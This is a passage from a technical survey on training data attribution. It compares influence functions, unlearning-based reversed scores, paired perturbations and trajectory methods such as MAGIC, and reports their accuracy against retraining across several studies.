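where h_i is its leverage. The influence function leaves out the denominator. It therefore underestimates the movement by a factor of 1.1 for B and C but by a factor of 5.5 for A. In the earlier three-number model, every example had the same leverage, 1/3, which is why the order survived there.

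High leverage also leads gradient-based methods to underestimate an example's importance. A pulls the line towards itself, so the model misses it by only 0.2, the smallest residual of the three. A model trained without A would miss it by 1.1. The small residual gives A a small gradient, so a small unlearning step hardly changes A's loss.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this can make the influence function rank the wrong example as the most influential, even in linear regression. They also show that a Taylor expansion of the parameter movement amounts to keeping only the first terms of the series 1 + h + h² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − h). Two terms are accurate to within 1% for B, but A needs 23 terms for the same accuracy.

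Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore the missing denominator. In the three-point example, this changes the influence scores to 0.150, 0.050 and −0.080 and corrects their order. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the query's loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regression, a linear classifier, with image, audio and email data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version came close to the retraining results.

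They also added a mislabelled picture of a car to the training set and estimated how much deleting it would change the model's output for that picture. Ordinary influence functions again tended to underestimate the change. A reversed score with a small step has the same limit, so it too can underrate a poisoned example that the model has fitted closely. The correction removes much of the appeal of reversal, because each training example has its own leverage, and calculating it requires the inverse Hessian and the example's features or gradients, which reversal is meant to avoid.

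In ordinary linear regression without redundant features, the leverages sum to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Leverage therefore matters little for a small model with a lot of data. Rubinstein and Hopkins confirmed this pattern by shrinking a dataset of film reviews. The influence function was accurate when there were far more examples than parameters, and became less accurate as the dataset shrank. On a set of 1,800 images with 2,048 features each, it was accurate only with strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters and adds curvature that remains when examples are deleted.

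### Two sources of error

The gap between a reversed score and the forward counterfactual splits into two parts:

$$\frac{R_i(s)}{s}-F_i=\Big[\frac{R_i(s)}{s}-I_i\Big]+\big[I_i-F_i\big],$$

where I_i = g_q^⊤H⁻¹g_i is the influence function's estimate of removal. The first bracket is the *step error*, which comes from unlearning the query by a finite amount. It shrinks with *s*. The second is the *linearisation error*, which comes from treating the removal of an example as if it were a small change. No choice of *s* affects it.

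For A at a weight of 1, the step error is +0.014 and the linearisation error is −0.168. These partly cancel, so reducing the step error alone makes the total error larger in magnitude. For B, the two errors are +0.006 and −0.010.

No single larger step makes the errors cancel for all three examples, because the weight at which the second-order terms match is different for each. It is about 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B, while for C it is negative, which would mean training on the query instead of unlearning it. A weight of 2 does put A first, as removal does, with the losses on A and B rising by 0.122 and 0.117. But larger steps also create new errors. At a weight of 10, the best fit is θ = 6 and the losses on all three examples rise. C's total score is then +4.5, although deleting C helps the model on the query.

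At a weight of 11, the unlearning objective no longer has a minimum. The best fit for a weight *s* below 11 is

$$\theta(s)=1+\frac{0.5\,s}{11-s}.$$

The query has a curvature of 1, so subtracting it 11 times cancels all the curvature of the training data. The objective becomes a straight line that decreases without bound as θ increases. With still larger weights, it becomes a parabola that opens downwards, and an optimiser would keep moving away from the query without converging.

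In a flexible model this can happen at much smaller weights. A language model's loss on a text grows without limit as the text's probability approaches zero. If the model can push one text's probability towards zero while the losses on its training data stay bounded, subtracting any positive multiple of that text's loss gives an objective with no lowest value. There may still be a local minimum near the trained parameters, and reciprocity concerns that minimum, but an optimiser that takes large steps or runs for too long can leave it. A limit on how far the query's loss may rise, like the one Serrà and colleagues use, is therefore valuable.

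### Paired perturbations

Step error does not have to be reduced by making the step tiny. Very small steps have a drawback of their own, because the score is then a difference between two nearly equal losses, and rounding errors can swamp it. An alternative is to train one copy of the model with the query's weight lowered by *s* and another with it raised by *s*, then take half the difference between their losses on each training example. Dividing by *s* gives

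$$P_i(s)=\frac{L(i;\theta_{-s})-L(i;\theta_{+s})}{2s}=-V_{iq}-\tfrac16 s^2\,V_{iqqq}-\dots,$$

where θ₋ₛ and θ₊ₛ are the parameters of the two copies. This is a *central difference*, a standard way to estimate a derivative numerically. The second-order terms are the same in both copies, so they cancel. The remaining error shrinks with the square of *s*, whereas the error of a one-sided score shrinks only in proportion to *s*. The two-copy method of Berdoz and colleagues has this form, except that they discard the sign.

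In the three-point example, a pair with a weight of 1 gives scores of 0.029, 0.046 and −0.073. The step error for A falls from 0.014 to 0.002. The score is now a good estimate of the influence function but a worse estimate of the effect of removing A.

Pairing can matter a lot when the aim is to estimate the derivative itself. *Equilibrium propagation* is an algorithm for training networks that settle into a steady state for each input. It lets the network settle, nudges the output towards the correct answer, lets it settle again, and estimates the gradient from the change between the two states. In networks whose steady states minimise an energy, the algorithm relies on the same exchange of derivatives as reciprocity, with the strength of the nudge in place of the query's weight.

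Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, found that nudging in only one direction gave a test error of 86.64% when classifying small images into ten classes, where guessing would give 90%. A pair of opposite nudges reduced the error to 11.68%. The 2021 version of the paper also reports results for a single nudge in a random direction, which cancels the bias on average. Four of five runs reached an error of about 12.6%, but the fifth was unstable and raised the average to 21.55%. Training repeats the biased estimate at every update, so errors can build up, which would not happen in a single attribution. These results show that one-sided bias can be serious, but they don't measure how much pairing would improve a ranking of training examples.

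The right step size depends on the model. *Symmetric Equilibrium Propagation for Thermodynamic Diffusion Training* (2026) bounds the bias from a finite nudge in terms of the system's stiffness, its higher derivatives and the size of the loss gradient. Similarly, in attribution the query's weight has to be smaller where the training objective is flatter, because the same weight moves the parameters further.

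Pairing also does not correct a failure of reciprocity itself, so even a very accurate central difference can estimate the wrong quantity. *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) separates the bias due to the finite nudge from the bias due to an asymmetric Jacobian, and notes that the nudge usually masks the asymmetry.

Researchers can use the same technique in the forward direction. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, by Sibo Ma and Julian Nyarko, slightly raises and lowers the weight of a training example, takes some gradient steps from the trained model in each case, and compares the two resulting outputs on the query. A variant halves the computation by simulating only the raised weight and reversing the resulting parameter movement to approximate the effect of lowering it. The second-order terms then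 no longer fully cancel, because the true movements are not exact opposites.

Ma and Nyarko tested the paired method on a network with 110,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its scores correlated at 0.49 with the results of retraining on many random subsets of the data, but at only 0.022 with the effects of removing single examples. Both correlations were at least as high as those of the other methods tested. Because the updates were paired, one-sided bias is unlikely to explain the low correlation for single examples. Linearisation error and random variation between training runs could both contribute.

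### Removing groups

The reversed score of a group is the sum of its members' scores, because all the losses come from the same unlearned model. This is true for any step size, with or without pairing.

Hu and colleagues describe two ways in which the effect of actually removing a group departs from such a sum. The first is *amplification*, where removing several similar examples has more effect than the sum of removing each one. For *c* identical copies, each with leverage *h*, the ratio of the group's effect on a prediction to the effect of one copy is

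$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

If two copies of an example each have a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. Interactions can also cause *cancellation*, where removing a second example partly undoes the effect of removing the first, even though removing either alone would change the prediction in the same direction. Correcting each score for leverage does not solve either problem, since both depend on how the examples interact.

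In practice, rankings of groups have been more accurate than these cases suggest. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose many of the groups to be hard cases, such as clusters of similar examples or examples with large influence on the same test point. They retrained a logistic regression model without each group. The influence function's estimates of the size of the effect were often badly wrong, usually too low, but their rank correlations with the actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99.

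The rankings also stayed fairly accurate for groups that arose naturally. In a set of texts about chemicals and diseases, each group contained the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and the rank correlation was 1. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the correlation for the effect of removing one worker's examples was weaker but still substantial, between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the genre.

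Koh and colleagues also constructed data on which the ranking fails. For some groups, the influence function and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs. Even when each group consisted of copies of a single example, the correlation could be low, because removing some groups left few other examples to constrain the same direction in parameter space, while removing others left many. They could not explain why the ranking was so much more reliable on real datasets. The high rank correlations in their experiments are therefore encouraging for reversed scores with small steps, but do not guarantee similar results on a new dataset.

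The more accurate approximation was a *Newton step*, which recalculates the Hessian without the group and then takes the same kind of step as the influence function. It gives the exact retrained parameters for quadratic losses. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, it was close to retraining on most of the datasets, even where the influence function was far off. This suggests that most of the linearisation error came from ignoring how removing the group changes the curvature. The part of V_qii containing H_i and its higher-order counterparts describe this effect.

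In a second paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate how the errors grow. They consider logistic regression with *n* examples and *d* normally distributed features, from which someone removes *k* examples at random. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average distance between the parameters that the influence function and the Newton step predict is

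$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

Removing the examples typically moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n, so the relative error of the influence function is roughly (k + d)/n when there are many more parameters than removed examples. Here d/n is the average leverage and k/n is the fraction of the data removed. By the same comparison, the relative error of the Newton step is only about √(kd)/n. Both results assume that *n* is much larger than *k*² and *d*², which is far from true for a large neural network. They also describe the size of the parameter error, not its effect on a particular query.

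Another remedy is to keep the second-order terms. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds the second-order movement of the parameters, leaving out the part with T on the assumption that it is small. It also estimates the query's loss from the gradient alone, which omits the part with H_q. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, when over 36% of the data was removed at random, the correlation with retraining was almost always more than 40% higher than for the first-order method. The improvement was slight for small random groups, but for groups of examples from the same class it was at least 15% at every size. That fits the theory, since removing similar examples pushes the parameters in a consistent direction.

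The correction was not enough when Basu and colleagues tried a network with two hidden layers on the same digits. Both the first-order and the second-order estimates were too small and did not correlate significantly with the effects of retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divide the gap between influence estimates and retraining in neural networks into five sources of error. They find that the estimates are often a good approximation to what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the trained network would adjust to a change in an example's weight if there were a penalty for moving its parameters and its outputs on the training data away from their current values. It can still help to find influential or mislabelled examples, but it starts from a network that has already learned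 from the example, whereas the forward counterfactual concerns a network trained without it.

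## How training dynamics and optimisers break the agreement

The proof of reciprocity compares models at a minimum of the training objective. Training runs usually stop before they reach one, and a model may have seen some examples only once, thousands of steps before the end. An example's effect then depends on when it appeared and what the model learned afterwards. Unlearning starts from the finished model, so a reversed score can reflect this history only through the final parameters.

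### The sensitivity of a finished run

Suppose training takes T steps of gradient descent with step size η. Step *t* computes the gradient of a batch at the parameters θ_t and moves them to θ_{t+1}. Now raise the weight of example *i* by a small amount ε at step *t* only. If g_i(t) is the example's gradient at that point, θ_{t+1} shifts by −ηε g_i(t). Every later step changes this shift, because the gradient of each batch depends on where the parameters are. A small shift δ before step *s* becomes J_s δ after it, where J_s = I − ηH_s and H_s is the Hessian of that step's batch. Multiplying these matrices through to the end of training gives the effect on the query's final loss:

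$$\frac{dL(q;\theta_T)}{d\varepsilon}=-\eta\,g_q(T)^{\top}J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,g_i(t).$$

An example contributes one such term for each step it appears in. Satoshi Hara, Atsushi Nitanda and Takanori Maehara introduced this estimate in 2019. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) call it SGD-influence and study its errors in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*

The adjoint method covers the whole training set in a single backward sweep along the training path. It starts with λ_T = g_q(T) and works backwards using λ_s = J_s^⊤λ_{s+1}. The influence of example *i* at step *t* is then −ηλ_{t+1}^⊤g_i(t). Following each example's shift forwards would take a separate calculation for every example.

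Swapping the roles of *i* and *q* gives the effect of reweighting the query at step *t* on the final loss of the example:

$$-\eta\,g_i(T)^{\top}J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,g_q(t)=-\eta\,g_q(t)^{\top}J_{t+1}\cdots J_{T-1}\,g_i(T).$$

The right-hand side is the transpose of the left, which is the same number. It differs from the forward formula in two ways: the steps come in the opposite order, and the query's gradient now comes from step *t* while the example's comes from the end. Neither difference matters for full-batch training at a settled minimum, where the gradients and the Hessian have stopped changing. Elsewhere, the two directions can disagree even though each J_s is symmetric. (If the model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, J_s need not be symmetric either.)

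The order of the training steps can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has two parameters and a step size of 1, the training example has constant gradient (0, 1), and the query has constant gradient (1, 0). After the reweighted step, training takes one step on the loss θ₁²/2 and then one on (θ₁ + θ₂)²/4. Reweighting the example shifts θ₂. The first step doesn't change this shift, and the second shifts θ₁ by half as much in the opposite direction, so the query's loss changes. Reweighting the query shifts θ₁, but the first step erases that shift, so the example's loss doesn't change.

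Unlearning after training departs even further from the forward formula, because it does not retrace the earlier steps. Suppose a training set contains two identical copies of a text, one seen near the start and one at the last step. Both copies have the same loss under every model, so every reversed score ranks them equally, even though their forward effects can be very different. In a direction where η times the curvature is 0.1, each later step removes a tenth of the remaining shift, so only about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. Timing matters less when training passes over the data many times in random order, since early and late appearances average out. It matters most for pretraining that uses each text once and for models trained in stages.

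### Differentiating through a real run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) carries out the adjoint calculation on full training runs. It fixes the initial parameters and the data order, so training on the same data always produces the same model. Its scores therefore predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data, not how a newly trained model would behave on average.

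The algorithm starts from the gradient of the query's loss at the end of the run. At each earlier step, it loads the training state and the batch, calculates how each example's weight affected the query through that step, and carries the adjoint one step further back. Many models are trained with *Adam*, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. For Adam, the training state includes these averages as well as the parameters, so the calculation also captures influence that passes through the averages. Memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

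To test MAGIC's scores, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Existing methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the other methods were not designed to follow one particular training run. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected of first-order estimates.

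*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with MAGIC, reports correlations of 0.91 for removing 1% of the data and 0.78 for removing 5% on the same type of classifier. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, both were above 0.99. The linearisation error described in the previous section therefore seems small for random 1% removals in these settings. When other first-order methods do badly on such tests, it is more likely because they estimate the derivative poorly.

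MAGIC needs training to be *smooth*, which means that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only what follows, but this leaves out the earliest data. Each query also takes, in practice, three to five times as much computation as training the model, far more than a practical reversed score needs. However, Chen and colleagues show that one backward sweep can measure any weighted combination of queries, since differentiation is linear, so a whole evaluation set need not take more computation than one query.

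MAGIC did much worse on a long training run from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, then compared MAGIC's scores with the results of removing blocks of data and retraining. When they attributed the full run of an 86-million-parameter model, the adjoint grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far beyond the range of standard 32-bit arithmetic, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the adjoint made every score finite but did not make them accurate.

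| Model and attributed steps | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| 86M parameters, full run, adjoint limited | 0.17–0.22 |
| 86M parameters, 400 steps | −0.08 |
| 86M parameters, 200 steps | 0.28 |
| 86M parameters, 100 steps | 0.57–0.94 |
| 152M parameters, 100 steps | 0.86–0.99 |

The short windows start from a saved checkpoint, and both the scores and the retraining cover only the steps that follow. Batch size also seems to matter. Windows with only 64 text blocks per step reached a correlation of 0.08, but they also had more steps, so the two causes are hard to separate.

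Lee and colleagues also scored the blocks in six of these windows by the inner product of each block's gradient with the query's gradient at a single checkpoint. A small step of plain gradient ascent on the query produces the same ranking. These scores predicted retraining poorly, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals. They still looked plausible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. This does not test reversal directly, because the gradients came from the start of each window, not the end.

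Scores that are accurate for one run may be of little use for another. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, optimiser or damping, the rankings of the same blocks correlated at no more than 0.09, and changing the random seed had a similar effect. Patterns across types of data were more stable, with worked examples of arithmetic consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. A claim about a type of data may therefore hold for a training recipe in general, even when the scores of individual passages change from run to run.

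### Influence that changes sign or fades

A training example can lower the loss on a query early in training and raise it later. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small network that learns the properties of plants and animals. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, and at this stage training on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow". It then learns to separate mammals from birds, and training on "dog" begins to raise the loss on "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" and tracking the losses over time gave a similar pattern. Removing an example briefly had the largest effect when the removal coincided with the peak in its estimated influence.

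The influence measurements use the covariance-based Bayesian method described earlier. Its two directions agree at every checkpoint, but the measured influence changes during training. A reversed score from the final model would show "dog" as opposing "sparrow" and would not show that "dog" helped earlier.

Their theory also predicts that influence can peak when a model moves from one kind of solution to another. Suppose the distribution over models puts a fraction π on the old solution and the rest on the new one. If the average losses on two items differ between the solutions by Δ_i and Δ_q, the split adds π(1 − π)Δ_iΔ_q to the covariance of the two items' losses. This term is largest when π is one half and disappears once the transition is complete. In language models, Lee, Smith and colleagues found sudden shifts in influence between tokens that lined up with known stages of learning,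 but unlike with the toy network, they had no exact solution to compare with.

The influence of a single text can also fade until it is too small to detect. Speck and Shepard (2026) measured this directly in *Learned, Then Lost* by training 32 language models with 124 million parameters each. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows in a batch with a row containing either one of two short, fluent passages or a short string of random characters. They left one set of runs unchanged and repeated every condition with eight random seeds. Runs with the same seed were identical up to the replacement.

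Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two fluent passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by 0.039 nats (a unit of log-probability) for the first passage and 0.044 for the second. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. For the first passage, the experiment could reliably detect effects of 0.025 nats or more, so the original effect had probably shrunk. For the second, the threshold was 0.079 nats, so the experiment could have missed the original effect even if it had not shrunk. Yet the altered runs ended far from their unaltered counterparts in parameter space, at 44% of the typical distance between runs with different seeds, and the distance hardly depended on what the row contained. The distance an example moves the parameters is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

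A reversed score could still be large for passages like these, because unlearning a query tends to raise the loss on passages that resemble it, even if the model would have behaved the same without being trained on those passages.

### Plain ascent and the retention term

Timing limits every method that uses only the final model. The unlearning run adds other errors. For example, plain gradient ascent omits the inverse Hessian. Suppose the Hessian at the trained optimum is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). Plain ascent gives A and B scores of 10 and 1, while the influence function gives them 0.1 and 1.

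More steps of plain ascent don't fix this. As long as the query's gradient stays roughly constant, they only multiply both scores by the same number. A retention term changes the result gradually. At the optimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero, so the first step is the same as in plain ascent. After that, the training loss pulls the parameters back, most strongly where the curvature is high. If the query has a small weight *s*, the parameters after *K* steps have moved by

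$$\delta_K=s\,\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^k g_q=s\,\big[I-(I-\eta H)^K\big]H^{-1}g_q.$$

As *K* grows, the term in brackets approaches the identity matrix, provided the step size is small enough for training to be stable, and the movement approaches sH⁻¹g_q. With a step size of 0.01, the scores divided by *s* are:

| Steps | A, plain ascent | B, plain ascent | A, with retention | B, with retention |
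|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 50.0 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With retention, B overtakes A at the eleventh step. If a method that keeps the training loss in its objective, as Serrà and colleagues' does, stops too soon, it can therefore still rank examples much as plain ascent would, because the flattest directions take longest to settle.

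Ordinary training builds up an inverse Hessian in the same way. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, approximates a stretch of training during which the average gradients and Hessian stay roughly constant. In a direction with curvature σ, *K* steps at learning rate η multiply the response to an example by (1 − e^{−ηKσ})/σ. This factor is close to 1/σ where the curvature is high and close to ηK where it is low. It behaves much like 1/(σ + 1/(ηK)), the factor in a damped influence function, so early stopping acts as damping whose strength depends on the length of training.

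Unlearning to full convergence is therefore not always right. If the original training stopped early, the data had little time to affect the model in flat directions, and a fully converged reversed score would exaggerate influence there. Had training lasted only ten steps under the conditions in the table, A and B would have had almost equal effects. In this idealised case, unlearning for as many steps as the original training would make the two directions of estimation agree but remove most of the saving in computation.

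Training in stages is harder to reproduce. According to the same approximation, the effect of data from an earlier stage is multiplied by e^{−ηKH}, where *K*, η and *H* are the later stage's values. Later training therefore erases the earlier data's influence in high-curvature directions and preserves it in low-curvature ones. An unlearning run on the final model has no separate factor for the earlier data. Bae, Lin and colleagues' method, SOURCE, estimates these factors from a handful of checkpoints. It predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in stages.

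The order of training stages also affects the unlearning run. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) considers two linear regression models that learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and so end with different parameters. Gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten amplifies part of this difference at every step, so the models' predictions diverge exponentially. With enough steps, at least one of the two must differ from a model retrained without that data.

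They tested the same idea on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same four stages of fine-tuning, with safety refusals placed first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals. In all but one combination of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusal phrases by 14.9 when the refusals came first and by 2.9 when they came last. Some pairs of models diverged even though they started unlearning with nearly identical predictions.

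A reversed method with a fixed number of ascent steps may therefore unlearn the query by very different amounts in models trained on the same data. Stopping at a fixed rise in the query's loss would make the amounts comparable, but it would not equalise the side effects. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on two phrasings of each unsafe answer in six different orders, then made it unlearn one phrasing. The other phrasing became less likely after two orders but not after the other four. If the unlearned phrasing were the query, the訓order of training would determine whether training examples with the other phrasing supported it. Yu and colleagues' results do not cover methods that use the retained data, so they do not rule out a retention term as a remedy.

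### Preconditioners and Adam

Most optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix before updating the parameters. Suppose this *preconditioner*, P, is symmetric and stays fixed during the unlearning run. The movement after *K* steps is then a weighted sum of terms such as Pg_q, PHPg_q and PHPHPg_q, where g_q is the gradient of the query's loss and H is the Hessian. The products P, PHP and PHPHP are symmetric because P and H are symmetric and each product reads the same in both directions. For small changes around the optimum, reweighting an example for *K* steps therefore changes the query's loss by as much as reweighting the query for *K* steps changes the example's loss. This reciprocity holds for any *K*, and it survives a learning-rate schedule or ordinary momentum, which change only the weights in the sum. With random batches, the Hessian varies from step to step, and the equality holds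 only on average.

A good preconditioner also shortens the run. In the example with A and B, P = H⁻¹ would give the influence function's ranking after one step. With any other fixed P, the scores after a few steps are still symmetric, but they may be far from the effect of retraining. If the run with retention converges, it reaches H⁻¹g_q whatever P is.

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of a running average of that entry's squares, so its preconditioner depends on the query instead of being fixed. If Adam starts without stored averages, its first step is approximately the step size times the sign of the gradient. Unlearning the query then moves both parameters equally, in the direction (1, 1), and gives A a score of 10 times the step size. Unlearning A moves only the first parameter and changes the query's loss by 1 times the step size. The two estimates now differ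 by a factor of ten, although both start from the same optimum. Reducing the query's weight does not restore the agreement, because the size of the first step does not depend on that weight.

Carrying over the optimiser's averages from training should help. If the query's weight is small, the average of squared gradients comes mainly from the training data and hardly depends on the query. Freezing that average makes the preconditioner completely fixed. Isonuma and Titov measured how much the choice of optimiser affects reversed scores on language models.

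The optimiser also matters in the forward direction. Under Adam, removing an example changes the gradient at one step and the scaling of later updates. Deng and colleagues extended SGD-influence to AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate term that shrinks the parameters. They trained four models with AdamW, removed single examples from the steps where they appeared, and replayed the rest of the run. The table shows the rank correlation between each estimate and the measured effects.

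| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Using the right formula improved the attributions in every case, but they were still poor in the run with the highest learning rate. Deng and colleagues found that the remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example appeared. Examples seen near the end of training were much easier to attribute, which fits the success of MAGIC on short windows.

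### Models that had not converged

If training stopped before reaching a minimum, a retention term resumes training as well as holding the model in place, so the losses on the training examples would change even without a query. The raw reversed score mixes this drift with the effect of unlearning.

In the three-number model, suppose training on 1, 2 and 6 had stopped at θ = 2 instead of continuing to 3, and the query is again 5. Subtracting the query's loss from the training objective gives an objective whose minimum is exactly 2. The unlearning run therefore stays at 2, and every example gets a misleading score of zero. A control run that continues training without subtracting the query's loss moves to 3. Subtracting the losses under the control run from those under the unlearning run gives −3, −1 and +7, which are the exact reversed scores for the converged model.

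The control run needs the same batches, learning rates, initial optimiser state and number of steps as the unlearning run. The paired method of the previous section needs no separate control, because the copies with raised and lowered query weights share the same drift, and subtracting one loss from the other cancels it.

Neither correction handles negative curvature, which is common before convergence. In a direction with a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of 1, the response to the query levels off near 1. If the curvature stayed at −1 instead, the response would pass 140 after 500 steps and keep growing. A penalty on moving away from the starting point can restore stability, but it adds damping to the score.

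A control run isolates only the query's effect on further training from the final checkpoint, whereas the forward counterfactual is how the original run would have gone without an example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that influence functions may struggle with unconverged models, while differentiating through the whole training run does not depend on convergence. MAGIC can do this differentiation accurately for a short run, or a short window of a longer one, but each query takes the compute of several training runs.

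## Controlled experiments that compare the directions

The proof guarantees that the two directions agree, but only for small changes at a well-behaved minimum. For a partly trained network or a large group of examples, the only way to find out whether they agree is to compute each separately and compare the results.

In an early study of reciprocity, *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, Sundararajan and Krichene (2022) compared people instead of pairs of examples. They asked whether people whose data train a model, such as a music recommender, gain as much from other people's data as others gain from theirs. They proved that the two totals are equal on average for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, if influence is measured with TracIn and the training data and later data come from the same distribution. The totals were also fairly well balanced in their tests on one recommendation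 dataset and two healthcare datasets. However, totals can balance even when pairs are not symmetric. If Ann's data help only Bob, Bob's help only Carol and Carol's help only Ann, all by the same amount, everyone gives as much as they receive but no pair is reciprocal.

### The mirrored-influence experiments

Ko and colleagues were the first to directly compare swapped pairs. For the forward direction, they retrained the model without some of the training data, and for the reversed direction, they retrained it with the test data added. Adding the query and subtracting it have equal and opposite effects for small changes, but not for larger ones. In the three-number model, subtracting the query raises the loss on the number 6 by 7, but adding it lowers that loss by only 2.75.

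Their first experiment used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. The loss therefore had a single minimum and retraining added almost no noise, so they could swap individual examples. For each dataset, they took the ten test images with the highest loss, correlated the two kinds of influence across the training examples for each image, and averaged the ten correlations.

The second experiment used a small convolutional network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Ko and colleagues measured the influence between 30 groups of training images and a set of correctly labelled test images, using groups to get effects larger than the random variation between runs. They mislabelled half of the training images, with the mislabelled share rising evenly from 0% in one group to 100% in another. They also kept the training sets to about 1,000 images so that each group would have a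 larger effect.

| Experiment | Correlation | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single examples | Pearson | 0.9975 | 0.9939 | 0.9673 |
| Logistic regression, single examples | Spearman | 0.9027 | 0.7274 | 0.8069 |
| Convolutional network, groups | Pearson | 0.9640 | 0.9752 | 0.8551 |
| Convolutional network, groups | Spearman | 0.9907 | 0.9915 | 0.8848 |

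The logistic regression results are good evidence that the theory works where its assumptions hold. They don't show that the two directions give effects of the same size, because Pearson correlation ignores scale. In the three-number model, for example, the effects of removing each number and of adding the query correlate at 0.996, although removing the 6 has three times the effect of adding the query.

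The rank correlations were lower, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the many training examples with nearly equal scores. If they are right, the low values matter little to someone who wants only the most influential examples. But neither coefficient shows whether the top ten examples were the same in both directions.

Choosing high-loss test images probably helped too. A badly misclassified image has a large gradient, so its effects stand out from numerical error. Its loss is also closer to a straight line, which reduces the part of the second-order error that comes from the query's own curvature. With two classes, the ratio of the loss's curvature to its slope, as the model's raw score changes, equals the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so the ratio is 0.01 for an image whose correct label gets a probability of 1%. But training on an image with a large gradient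 moves the model further, which increases the error. Ko and colleagues chose these images because people often want to debug misclassifications. A generative model usually assigns its own outputs a fairly low loss, so the results may not carry over to those outputs.

The graded label noise makes the network experiment easier in a different way. A group with many wrong labels harms the model's performance on correctly labelled test images, and training on those test images raises the loss on wrong labels. Both scores therefore follow the share of wrong labels. If they depended only on that share and independent noise, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the difference between the cleanest and the worst group, their correlation would still be about 0.9. Comparing groups with equal shares of wrong labels would be a harder test.

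The correlations for the network also depended on the settings. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation was 0.69 with 50 test images and 0.86 with 1,000. It was 0.75 when 20% of the training labels were wrong, 0.97 at 30%, and 0.86 at 50%, which rose to 0.90 with a different number of training epochs. Ko and colleagues explain that too few wrong labels leave the groups hard to tell apart, while too many prevent the model from learning properly. This is reasonable, but it means the high correlations come from conditions chosen to make the groups differ strongly. They also acknowledge that existing theory does not adequately describe changes as large as adding or removing whole groups.

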